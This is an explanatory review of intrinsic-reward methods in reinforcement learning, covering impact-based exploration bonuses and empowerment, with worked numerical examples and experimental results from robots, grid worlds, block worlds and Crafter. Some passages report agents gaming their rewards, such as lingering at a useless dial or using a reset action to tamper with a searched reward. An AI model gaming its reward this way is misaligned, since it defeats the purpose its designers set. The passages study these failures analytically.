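The matrix C adds up φφᵀ over the earlier states, plus a small constant on the diagonal. For example, with two features and a constant of 1, an agent that has seen the features (1, 0) a hundred times in an episode earns 1/101, or about 0.01, for seeing them again, but 1 for seeing (0, 1). The mixture (0.6, 0.8) earns about 0.64, because it is only partly familiar. The reward can therefore fall even if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice. E3B achieved the best results to date on 16 MiniHack tasks. Like RIDE, it learns its features with an inverse model, but it doesn't use the distance between consecutive states, so it rewards variety instead of the size of a change.

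Restarting the count in each episode also has a drawback. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared counts of the agent's position over one episode with counts over the whole of training. With a new map in every episode, agents using the episode count achieved an average reward of 0.87, and those using the whole-training count achieved 0.00. In a fixed map with several dead-end corridors, the episode count gave 0.10 and the whole-training count gave 0.96. An agent whose count restarts earns the same bonus in any corridor, so it has no reason to try a different one in the next episode. Multiplying the two bonuses gave more reliable results across both settings.

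### Large changes and rare changes

Parisi and colleagues question whether agents should be rewarded for the size of a change. In one of their examples, a grid represents the agent as 10 and a key as 5. If an empty square is 0, a single step changes two squares by 10 each, a Euclidean distance of about 14, while picking up the key changes one square by 5. An agent rewarded for this distance gets more reward for taking a step than for picking up the key. RIDE's learned features avoid this encoding, but the reward still depends on how strongly those features respond to each event.

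Their method, C-BET, rewards rare changes instead:

r_int = 1 / (N(s_t+1) + N(c))

Here c is the change between the two states, and N counts how often the agent has met the new state or the change. Picking up a key is rare, so the agent gets a larger reward for it than for taking another step. The counts carry over between episodes but restart at random moments to stop the reward from vanishing.

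In *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021) present DoWhaM, a method that counts actions and gives the largest rewards for those that usually have no effect but do have one this time. "Pick up", for instance, works only in front of an object. If an agent spent most of its time successfully toggling doors, toggling would no longer be an action that rarely works, so its reward would fall.

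Seurin and colleagues also examined what RIDE agents do without a task reward. In a room with keys, balls and boxes in the corners, the agents stayed near the centre and seldom reached the objects. In a corridor with side rooms, they mostly stayed in the corridor. They picked up the key, entered the locked room and took the ball in fewer than 0.6% of episodes, compared with 7% for DoWhaM agents. RIDE gave a high reward for doors in the original study, but an agent can take many steps for every door it opens, so small rewards for movement may add up to more than a few large ones for objects.

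Objects can also distract agents. As the researchers added more objects to the rooms, every method they tested got worse at reaching the exit, although DoWhaM still reached it consistently in the most crowded version.

### Robots that explore by impact

In *Focus on Impact*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2022) used impact as the main exploration reward for a simulated robot that had to map realistic indoor spaces it had never seen. They estimated visit counts in two ways instead of using exact counts. One method divided the floor into a grid and counted visits to each cell, and the other used a pseudo-count from a density model of the camera images.

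The table shows results after 1,000 steps in the test buildings of the Matterport3D collection.

| Reward | Area seen (m²) | Area mapped correctly (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact, with density model | 212.0 | 174.2 |
| Impact, with grid | 190.0 | 168.6 |
| Count only, with density model | 172.4 | 140.2 |
| Count only, with grid | 194.8 | 144.3 |
| Prediction error | 185.4 | 130.1 |
| Area covered | 193.2 | 142.9 |
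| Map accuracy, using the true layout | 174.8 | 153.8 |

With the density model, adding impact to the count improved both measures. With the grid, adding impact slightly reduced the area seen but produced a better map, probably because the robot kept better track of its position. Its average position error was 0.22 metres, compared with 1.25 metres for the count alone. Bigazzi and colleagues also ran the system on a real wheeled robot, which explored without getting stuck or bumping into obstacles.

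The robot earned more of this reward when its camera view changed more, for example as it entered a different room. "Impact" here means a change in what the agent perceives, so the robot could earn the reward without moving any objects. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes the same approach and repeats the argument that impact gives a steadier signal during an episode than curiosity does.

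### Work since 2025

Recent robotics research often rewards a narrower set of changes. *ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards a robot hand for new contact patterns, meaning new combinations of fingers and regions of an object. A reward for new distances between hand and object may never lead the hand to touch anything. For robots that move objects as they move around, *CAIMAN* (2025) rewards the causal influence of an action on what happens next. This comes closer to measuring whether the agent made a difference than the distance between two states does.

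Results with general-purpose agents are mixed. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added the C-BET reward to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated with that model. The task reward rose modestly in Crafter, a survival game, but fell and varied more between runs in a MiniGrid task that required finding a key and unlocking a door. Ferrao and Cunha suggest that the behaviour C-BET encouraged did not fit the MiniGrid task. But C-BET helped a different learning algorithm in MiniGrid, so the mismatch must also depend on how the agent learns.

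In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to decide which changes to reward. The agent had four "needs", each starting at 0.5, and satisfied them by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or toggling a door or box. In the reward that the search selected, only the need for new views grew back after being satisfied. The first toggle in an episode earned about 0.10, the first pickup 0.16 and the first drop 0.24. Repeats earned nothing, so toggling a door 100 times earned no more than toggling it once.

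On a task Metoyer had kept out of the search, agents with this reward averaged a success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.064 for a novelty reward and 0.004 for the task reward alone. Only 4 of 20 runs solved the task reliably. All 20 did with an earlier, hand-designed reward that singled out picking up the key and opening the locked door. Specifying which changes mattered may explain the gap, but the need to open the door also grew back under the hand-designed reward, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Agents could also tamper with the searched reward. When Metoyer added a free action that reset the needs, the average success rate on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

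### Wanted and unwanted changes

The distance in the RIDE formula is the same in both directions, so when the counts are equal, opening a door earns as much reward as closing it. Knocking over a stack of boxes in one step would likewise earn as much as restoring it in one step. The formula measures the size of a change, not whether anyone wanted it. It also compares only consecutive states, so a robot that opened a tap would earn reward for the immediate visible change, whether or not the room flooded an hour later.

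Raileanu and Rocktäschel acknowledge that their agent may be drawn to large but undesirable changes. They tested this in a grid with moving obstacles, where chasing them could bring high intrinsic reward. A collision subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach its goal.

This is a limited test, because the designers had already identified the unwanted event and penalised it. Collisions also ended the episode, which cut off all further impact reward and gave the agent a second reason to avoid them. The experiment does not test whether the agent avoids damage that the task reward leaves out. Raileanu and Rocktäschel propose that future methods distinguish desirable from undesirable impact. Some safety researchers take the opposite approach to RIDE and penalise impact.

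## Empowerment: rewards for having control

Empowerment depends on the changes an agent could make, whereas an impact reward depends on the changes it does make. A robot beside a light switch has more empowerment than one in a bare corridor, even if it never touches the switch. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, because they wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or machine without a specific goal. Money, high rank among chimpanzees and a wide choice of moves in the board game Othello all seemed valuable to them because each provides more options. Their rule of thumb was to keep one's options open, everything else being equal.

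### Control as the capacity of a channel

In communication theory, a channel turns a transmitted signal into a received one. Its capacity is the most information, in bits, that the received signal can contain about the transmitted one. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its later observation as the received one. For a single step, this gives

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

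Here s is the current state, A is the action, S′ is what the agent observes next, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The mutual information I depends on these probabilities, and is zero for an agent that always takes the same action, because an observer who already knows the action learns nothing more about it from the result. Taking the maximum over all possible p(a) removes this dependence, so E(s) measures what the agent could do in state s, regardless of how it actually behaves.

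Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, stress that the probabilities that achieve the maximum do not describe how an empowerment-seeking agent acts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to a person working alongside a robot, likewise treats them only as a way to score the state.

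An effect adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. An effect doesn't have to be useful, though. An animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light gains empowerment from seeing the flash, even if the flash serves no purpose. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options "available and visible" to an organism.

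### Four moves and a dial

Suppose a robot in a grid can move north, south, east or west. It always moves as intended, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. From the centre, the four moves lead to four different squares, so the robot controls log₂ 4 = 2 bits of what it observes next. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and have the same result, so the robot controls only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. When states are discrete and nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

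Now suppose one square contains a dial that the robot can set to any of 100 positions in a single step.

| Situation | Distinguishable results | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end with one exit | 2 | 1 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Centre | 4 | 2 |
| Dial, counting only its settings | 100 | 6.64 |

If the robot receives its empowerment as a reward at each step, it earns at least 664 bits for spending 100 steps at the dial, and at most 200 for spending them moving around the rest of the grid. It therefore has a strong incentive to stay, even if the dial doesn't operate anything. Unlike a curiosity reward for prediction error, this reward doesn't fade once the robot knows what each setting looks like.

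The noisy television has the opposite effect. The robot can choose whether to change the channel but not which channel comes up, so the television adds only one option, no matter how many channels it has.

Belikov compares an agent stuck at a switch with many settings to a person hooked on a computer game, which also offers immediate and predictable control. He doubts that a change to the agent alone can solve the problem. He suggests giving the agent a limited supply of energy and making its movements less reliable when the supply runs low, so it has to leave the switch to recharge.

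Salge and colleagues note that empowerment, unlike curiosity, is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that knows little about its world can settle in a state that offers many options. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021) instead proposes rewarding the agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. In small grid worlds, this agent still sought new states but concentrated on areas where it perceived it had more influence.

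### Looking several steps ahead

A single step can be too short to reveal what an agent controls. Belikov illustrates this with an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. A display shows 0 after the first choice. After the second, it shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they were the same, an operation called exclusive or (XOR).

The first choice does not affect the next observation, so its one-step value is zero. If the agent made that choice at random and has forgotten it, the second choice also has a value of zero, because either option is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1. But the two choices together determine the final display and carry 1 bit, which adding up the single-step values would miss.

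Klyubin and colleagues defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the observation at the end. In their experiments, an agent on an unlimited grid could stay still or move in four directions. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box blocked some paths, which reduced empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could not perceive the pushable box, its empowerment was again 5.93 bits everywhere.

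The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Closed-loop versions let later actions depend on what the agent has observed. This can increase empowerment, for example when a robot needs to see where it has slipped before it can correct its course.

### Exact calculation

When results are random, counting them is not enough to measure empowerment, and the usual exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In a small example of how it works, adapted from *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), an agent has two buttons. Button A always leaves a lamp off, and button B turns it on half the time.

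The algorithm first gives each button a probability of 0.5, so the lamp is on a quarter of the time. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how far each button's results differ from this average, which gives about 0.42 bits for A and 0.21 bits for B. The algorithm multiplies each button's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. B's probability falls to about 0.46. Further rounds bring it towards 0.4, where both divergences equal 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. Choosing the buttons equally often would transmit only 0.311 bits.

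The amount of computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. With continuous observations, each round also requires estimating averages by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) described the algorithm as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while operating, and proposed an approximation.

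### Guessing the action from its result

One widely used approximation trains an inverse model, as in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, but uses its success at guessing the action to calculate the reward:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

The first term contains the probability that the inverse model assigns to the agent's action, and the second contains the probability that the policy assigned to it. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict in advance but easy to identify from its result.

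In the centre of the grid, a robot chooses each of its four moves with probability 1/4. A well-trained inverse model can identify every move, so each earns 0 + 2 = 2 bits. In the corner, the two moves into open squares also earn 2 bits each, but the two moves into walls earn only 1 bit each because the model cannot distinguish one from the other. The average in the corner is therefore 1.5 bits.

This is less than the corner's empowerment of 1.58 bits because the robot hits a wall too often. The robot would reach 1.58 bits if it moved to each open square a third of the time and hit a wall the remaining third. A poor inverse model would lower the estimate further. The average reward is a lower bound on empowerment because it cannot exceed the mutual information under the current policy, which cannot exceed the empowerment of the state. The method is practical because few actions could have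 caused a given transition, so guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the next state.

Over several steps, the estimate can reward an agent for effects it did not have. Belikov describes a robot that watches a dealer draw random cards and stack them on a table. The robot waves its left hand for a red card and its right hand for a black one, so anyone who knows this habit can later work out its movements from the stack. One form of the reward gives the robot 1 bit per card, although its waving had no effect on the stack. The two are correlated only because both depend on the cards. Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it avoids this mistake by treating actions as free choices, not responses to what the agent sees.

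Another form of the reward corrects for this by using the probability of each action given what the robot has just seen. A robot that always copies the card earns nothing, because the card fully determines its choice. But if the robot also has a notebook, it can earn the most by writing a random symbol at every step, because each choice is unpredictable beforehand and can be read exactly from the page later. With a 26-letter alphabet, ten steps of random writing earn about 47 bits. Unlike the waving, the writing gives the robot real control over what it later observes, but the text is meaningless.

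### Skill discovery

Long sequences of actions are easier to handle if the agent chooses a whole way of behaving at once. In skill discovery, the policy receives an extra input z, drawn at random at the start of an episode and then held fixed. Each value of z defines a skill. A classifier tries to identify the skill from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

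where q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits when the classifier is certain and correct, and nothing when it can only guess. The agent therefore learns to visit different states under different skills.

As Belikov explains, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") also rewards the agent for varying its actions within each skill. This makes the classifier rely on where the agent goes rather than how it moves. The classifier can work from single states, so the method avoids comparing entire sequences of actions.

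Skills that are easy to tell apart are not necessarily useful. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and can see its own position. It can assign each skill a direction and take only a tiny step that way, and the classifier will still identify the skill. A robot might similarly learn to wave its arms in different patterns. The reward also gives no information about how to combine skills to achieve a goal.

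### Potential and effective empowerment

Skill discovery measures how much control a particular set of skills exerts. *The Geometry of Empowerment* calls this effective empowerment and distinguishes it from potential empowerment, the maximum that any set of skills could achieve from the same state. In the paper's analogy of a hiker on a mountain, an agent seeking potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while an agent maximising effective empowerment takes different trails down.

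A robot that stands beside the dial without touching it has at least 6.64 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment. If it sets the dial at random, its effective empowerment is 6.64 bits. Rewarding potential empowerment therefore favors staying near the dial, while rewarding effective empowerment favors turning it.

Most skill-discovery methods start each episode in roughly the same state, so they do not teach the agent to look for a better place to start. Their skills provide a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state. This bound can be loose when, as in DIAYN, the agent chooses equally among a finite number of skills. In the lamp example, using the two buttons equally transmits 0.311 bits instead of 0.322. Ji and colleagues prove that drawing skills uniformly from a continuous range avoids this loss, because the policy can assign a larger part of the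 range to behaviour that should occur more often.

### Why the value can be infinite

Suppose a robot can move its arm exactly to any point along a one-metre rail. If its sensor distinguishes positions 1 centimetre apart, the robot has about 100 distinguishable results, or 6.64 bits. At a resolution of 1 millimetre, it has about 10 bits, and at a thousandth of a millimetre about 20. In a continuous world without noise, the number of distinguishable results has no limit, so empowerment is infinite. An agent can also increase its empowerment by making larger movements, so designers have to restrict the range of movement.

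An agent may earn a high reward for skills that shift a joint by slightly different amounts, because the differences between results can be arbitrarily small as long as the classifier can tell them apart. Adding noise to actions or observations makes very small differences unreliable, so the scale of the noise determines how large a difference must be to be rewarded.

### One policy to find options, another to use them

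*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in October, uses skill discovery to estimate potential empowerment and then trains an agent to seek it. The algorithm is called SEE, for Skills Estimate Empowerment. It trains two policies. One moves to states from which many skills work, and the other carries out the skills. A round of training proceeds as follows:

1. The first policy runs for a fixed time, typically 100 steps, and ends in a state s₀.
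2. The algorithm draws a random skill z, and the second policy carries it out from s₀ for several hundred steps.
3. A classifier learns to identify z from a starting state and a later state.
4. The second policy earns a reward for reaching states from which the classifier can identify the skill. Another network, the critic, learns to predict how much of this reward a skill will earn from a given state.
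5. The algorithm averages the critic's predictions for eight random skills. The average estimates the empowerment of a state and serves as the first policy's reward for being there.

A skill z is a direction, represented by a list of numbers. The classifier computes features φ of the two states and gives a high score when the change between them points in that direction:

score = z · (φ(later state) − φ(starting state)) / 0.1

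A more flexible classifier made training less stable and the behaviour worse, because it could fit small details of the collected data. For tasks with continuous movements, the researchers also added noise to the states while training the classifier, so that tiny movements would not count as distinct skills.

Designers must also choose which variables the classifier receives. With a simulated four-legged robot and a ball, the researchers gave it all 42 variables in one version and only the ball's position in another. This determined whether the robot went to the centre of the arena or to the ball. In the survival game Crafter, they used only the agent's inventory. Including health or hunger could have rewarded the agent for learning to control these values precisely, for example with a skill that lowered its health.

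Two earlier methods, VIM and LatentGCE, estimate open-loop empowerment. VIM learns to recover sequences of actions from their results, and LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the environment whose capacity has an exact formula. In tests on a pendulum and a ball in a box, LatentGCE correctly found the highest empowerment when the pendulum was upright and the ball was in the centre, but VIM did not. SEE worked reliably in the larger continuous tasks, but neither earlier method did. The comparison depends partly on the researchers' own versions of VIM and LatentGCE, because complete public code was not available.

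SEE's estimates are also approximate. To keep them a lower bound on empowerment, the algorithm must subtract a correction based on other skills' scores from each skill's score. The correction discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. Agents trained this way completed seven or eight of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. Those trained without the correction completed more than nine, but their reward was no longer a valid estimate of empowerment. In the continuous tasks, reusing old experience under new skill labels made training more efficient but introduced bias and made some skills alike.

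### Whether more options mean better preparation

Salge and colleagues hypothesised that seeking empowerment prepares an agent for a range of later goals. An important exception, they noted, is that the agent will not seek out a goal state that has little empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a partial proof of the hypothesis and shows where it fails.

The paper proves that states with high potential empowerment are central, meaning that they give access to widely differing distributions of future states. These states need not be in the physical centre. In one grid world, the agent needed a key to enter certain areas, and the most empowered state was being in the middle of the room while holding the key.

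Doorways can also have high values. Suppose an agent is at a junction with four corridors. It needs four attempts on average to reach a particular corridor if it picks at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right corridor. On a log scale, the difference is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1, or 2 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment equals the largest average difference of this kind when the number of states is finite. The values also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In a grid with two rooms, a short horizon gave high values to both the doorway and the middle of each room, while a longer one favoured the doorway.

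The paper then examines how well the agent could do if it learned its task only after reaching such a state. If rewards are random and favour no state in advance, higher empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the average reward from the best skill. But a state with more empowerment can still give a lower average reward. Suppose one starting point gives reliable access to two destinations, so it has an empowerment of 1 bit. Another gives access to three, but the agent reaches its chosen destination only 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time. The second point has an empowerment of about 0.83 bits. If the destinations have independent, normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best option gives an average reward of 0.56 from the first point and 0.66 from the second.

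The guarantee fails when the later task depends on some states much more than others, because empowerment doesn't account for which states matter. The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds, where an agent can have unlimited empowerment over differences so small that every skill earns almost the same reward.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

The methods above need an agent that can try its skills in the environment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, October 2026) presented a way to estimate potential empowerment from recordings alone. This is difficult because recordings show what an agent did but not which skill it was trying to carry out, so there are no labels for training a classifier.

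The method creates 50 skills and links recorded transitions to learn where each one would lead. If an action leads from one state to a second, the states reachable from the second must also be reachable from the first. The method can therefore predict the results of a policy that nobody has run. It adjusts the policy so that different skills lead to different futures, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded actions. It estimates empowerment from how distinct these futures are. A small amount of action noise keeps nearly identical paths from counting as completely different.

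In a simulated maze, the estimate was highest at two junctions and low in dead ends and at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to random places. For a robot arm, the estimate rose as the gripper approached a block, but fell while the arm carried the block through the air, because the gripper had to stay closed. Nobody can calculate the true values in these environments, so Garg and colleagues could only check that the maps looked plausible. None of the four existing methods they adapted for comparison produced a similar map, and one gave almost every state the maximum value.

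Garg and colleagues then used the estimate to help agents explore. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in an episode, including earlier steps, and gave the agent a bonus based on this prediction. An agent could therefore visit a junction and move on without losing the bonus. They avoided adding empowerment directly to the reward because this could keep an agent from leaving a state with many options. They reduced the bonus to zero halfway through training. The bonus improved learning in five combinations of task and recorded data and made little difference in the others.

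## What empowerment-seeking agents do to their surroundings

An agent can gain empowerment by moving to a place with more options, such as the centre of a room, or by changing its current surroundings. A second agent may be able to climb a staircase that the first one built, but it gains nothing from the first one's walk to the centre. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, studied agents that could rebuild a small block world inspired by the computer game Minecraft.

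### Digging and building in a block world

Each cell of the world is empty or holds a block of earth or the agent. Each turn, the agent takes one of twelve actions, which are stepping in one of four directions, acting on one of the six cells next to it, destroying the block it is carrying, or doing nothing. Acting on a cell picks up the block there if the agent is carrying nothing, and otherwise puts down the agent's block if the cell is empty. An agent with nothing beneath it falls one cell per turn, but earth stays in place even in mid-air.

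The agent does not learn. It has a perfect simulator of its world, and chooses each action as follows:

1. It simulates each of the twelve actions.
2. From each resulting state, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions.
3. It counts the different locations where these sequences end. The logarithm of this number is its estimate of the state's empowerment.
4. It takes the action that leads to the highest estimate, and picks at random if there is a tie.

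Checking every sequence would require simulating 12¹⁵ of them, or about 15 quadrillion, for each action. The random sample misses some locations that few sequences reach, so the estimate tends to be too low. The count includes only the agent's location, so blocks affect the estimate only by opening or closing routes.

Salge and colleagues gave the same program three different bodies. Each agent spent 1,000 turns in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 cells, where earth filled the lowest five levels. It started in the middle of the surface.

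| Body | How it moves | What it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Can step up one block | Dug down and built staircases with the blocks |
| Non-climbing | Cannot step up | Stayed where it was |
| Flying | Can move up and down, and does not fall | Cleared the central column and destroyed the blocks |

The climbing agent's behavior varied most from run to run. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the agent then mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. Blocks only got in the flying agent's way. It often left those in the corners standing, because clearing them would have added too little empowerment to justify leaving the middle.

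The non-climbing agent stayed on the surface because it could never have climbed out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate was misleading, however, because it included cells below the surface that the agent could dig down to, even though the agent would have lost most of its other options by going there. A stricter measure, called sustainable empowerment, counts only states from which the agent can return.

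An earlier experiment suggests that the structures came from the search for empowerment, not just from the available actions. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) compared a climbing agent with one that acted at random. The climbing agent had built a stair-like structure after about 100 steps, while the random agent left the earth almost unchanged.

### One agent's improvement, another's obstacle

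Salge and Polani expected that an agent whose building made the world more empowering for itself would also make it more empowering for its neighbours. They wrote that a group could therefore improve its surroundings together, like insects building a hive.

The 2014 experiments tested this idea on agents with different bodies. On each turn, the researchers estimated how many locations an agent with a different body could reach if it took the builder's place. The climbing agent's final world offered less control to agents with either of the other two bodies. The estimates for those bodies had varied widely during construction, and the world sometimes suited a flying agent well by accident, for example between turns 500 and 600. The flying agent's world was also poorly suited to the other two bodies.

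The non-climbing agent was the exception. Its body limited it almost everywhere, so the other bodies had more control than it did even in its own world. But they had less control in that world than in the ones they had rebuilt for themselves.

Climbing and flying agents each did better in the world they had rebuilt than in the other's, so one body being better overall cannot explain the pattern. But the published curves show only single runs that the researchers considered typical. The newcomer also always took over the exact spot the builder had chosen, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the rebuilt world from the value of that spot.

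Even so, the hive idea seems to hold only for agents that move in similar ways. A second climbing agent could use the stairs immediately, but they would obstruct a flying agent. The builder's empowerment estimate leaves out this loss because it covers only the builder's own movements.

### Bridges, caves and islands in lava

The next experiments added lava blocks, which kill any agent next to them. A dead agent can't move, so every sequence of actions ends in the same cell and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This gives the agent a reason to avoid lava, even without a penalty for dying.

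In a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of the surface. The agent usually picked up a block one cell away from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. It could do this without planning the whole bridge because each action, starting with picking up the block, led to a state with more options than the other actions would have.

In another world, of 8 × 3 × 7 cells, the lava started above ground in one corner and spread every five turns. Salge and colleagues watched about 50 runs, and no agent died. The agents protected themselves in three ways:

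- Most often, the agent put a block down at the level of the lava and stood on it. Some of these islands were a single block, on which the agent then did nothing.
- Other agents dug a hole, covered it and excavated tunnels underneath. They ended up with more room to move than those on islands.
- A few combined blocks and trenches to stop the lava, usually with the help of changes they had already happened to make.

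Only the random sampling differed between runs. Early on, every action had an estimated 55 to 65 reachable locations, so chance could easily change which action scored highest. As the lava approached, the dangerous actions scored clearly lower and chance mattered less.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary penalty for touching lava would probably also have kept an agent alive. But the penalty would have given the agent no reason to extend its cave or connect its island to others.

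Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) report in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* that random sampling could overlook a large gain when reaching it required very specific first moves, such as those needed to cross a bridge. They proposed a search that spends more of its simulations on first moves that have already led to new locations.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced the VIM method, showed similar behaviour in agents that looked five steps ahead and estimated empowerment from images instead of with a perfect simulator. The agents built walls against flowing lava and fled from a predator that sent them to a random location if it caught them. In a world with a locked door, the key was valuable only because it opened another room, so empowerment was highest around the key until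 the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

### Gathering, tools and shelter in Crafter

The block worlds had fewer than 200 cells. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Crafter, a much larger survival game, using SEE, which rewards an agent for reaching states from which many skills work. A Crafter player has to eat, drink, fight enemies, collect materials and make tools. The game records 22 achievements, and the SEE agents received no reward for any of them. According to *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), some achievements are independent and test how widely an agent explores, while others build on earlier ones and test how far it progresses.

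The agents' average of seven to eight achievements per episode comes from five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. It counts achievements from both stages of an episode, in which the agent seeks empowerment for 100 steps and then carries out one random skill for up to 900 steps. In one illustrated example, the agent collected wood and made a crafting table and a wooden sword in the first stage. From there, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy.

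The best earlier result for an agent with only an intrinsic reward was about 5.5 achievements. It came from the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), which favours states and actions that reveal little about where the agent will end up. That method had outperformed random network distillation, E3B and the intrinsic curiosity module in a fast version of the game.

Ji and colleagues say the two methods received the same amount of training, but the comparison is not fully controlled. The methods used different learning algorithms. To train its classifier, SEE also took about nine extra steps in copies of the game for every ten counted as training.

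The agents behaved like those in the block worlds. They gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. For comparison, they trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

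Empowerment covered only the inventory, a list of 12 numbers, so an agent could gain it only by becoming able to change what it carried. Gathering materials and making tools follow fairly directly from this, so they are less surprising than survival. The inventory does not include health, but an agent has to stay alive to keep changing its inventory.

The house is harder to interpret because placing a plant or a table uses up materials, which changes the inventory whether or not it keeps enemies out. So some of the building may be a by-product of controlling the inventory. The main illustrations of gathering, building and fighting each come from a single training run. Ji and colleagues also show placed tiles in selected episodes from the other four runs, but they give no figures for how often agents built shelters or whether the shelters helped them survive.

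### A ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues also tested SEE with two simulated robots. One test, AntSoccer, used a four-legged robot and a ball. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot's skills kicked or dribbled the ball in different directions, and during training the ball reached 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares. With a more flexible classifier, the ball reached only 280 squares, and the skills barely moved it. An agent trained with LatentGCE, an earlier method, sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where there should be fewer ways to move it.

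In BuilderBench, a robot gripper started far from three cubes in the corner of its play area. It was rewarded for empowerment over the cubes' positions. The gripper learned to move behind the cubes and stay there, and its different skills then knocked them in different directions. It gained control over the cubes without building anything, because scattering them was enough to make its skills distinguishable.

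The empowerment-seeking policy stayed close to the cubes, much as the climbing agent had stayed at the top of its stairs. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) found that agents maximising empowerment tend to settle into such fixed behaviour. They regard this as a general weakness and proposed rewarding varied actions directly.

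### Several agents at once

When agents share a world, one agent's actions can make the results of another's less predictable. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat this as interference on a communication channel. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment in bits is

E = ½·log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

With a signal power of 3 and a noise power of 1, the agent controls 1 bit. If a second agent adds interference with a power of 2, the first agent's control falls to 0.5 bits.

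The strength of the interference with each agent depends on how the others might act. The method therefore adjusts the agents' possible actions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own possible actions. Each agent then acts to increase its empowerment, assuming that the others do nothing. The agents do not learn, because the calculation uses the known equations of motion.

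The first experiment linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured only its influence over its own pendulum's angle. If one agent was much stronger, it usually raised its pendulum upright, where empowerment is highest, and held it there, while the tendon restricted the weaker agent. If the agents were similar in strength, both could get their pendulums upright. Each then generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated its partner, so cooperation depended on neither agent being able to dominate.

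When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left pendulum reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it had been too weak to do so when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents did not seek empowerment, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost much of its control over its own heading. When every agent sought control over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment remained much higher.

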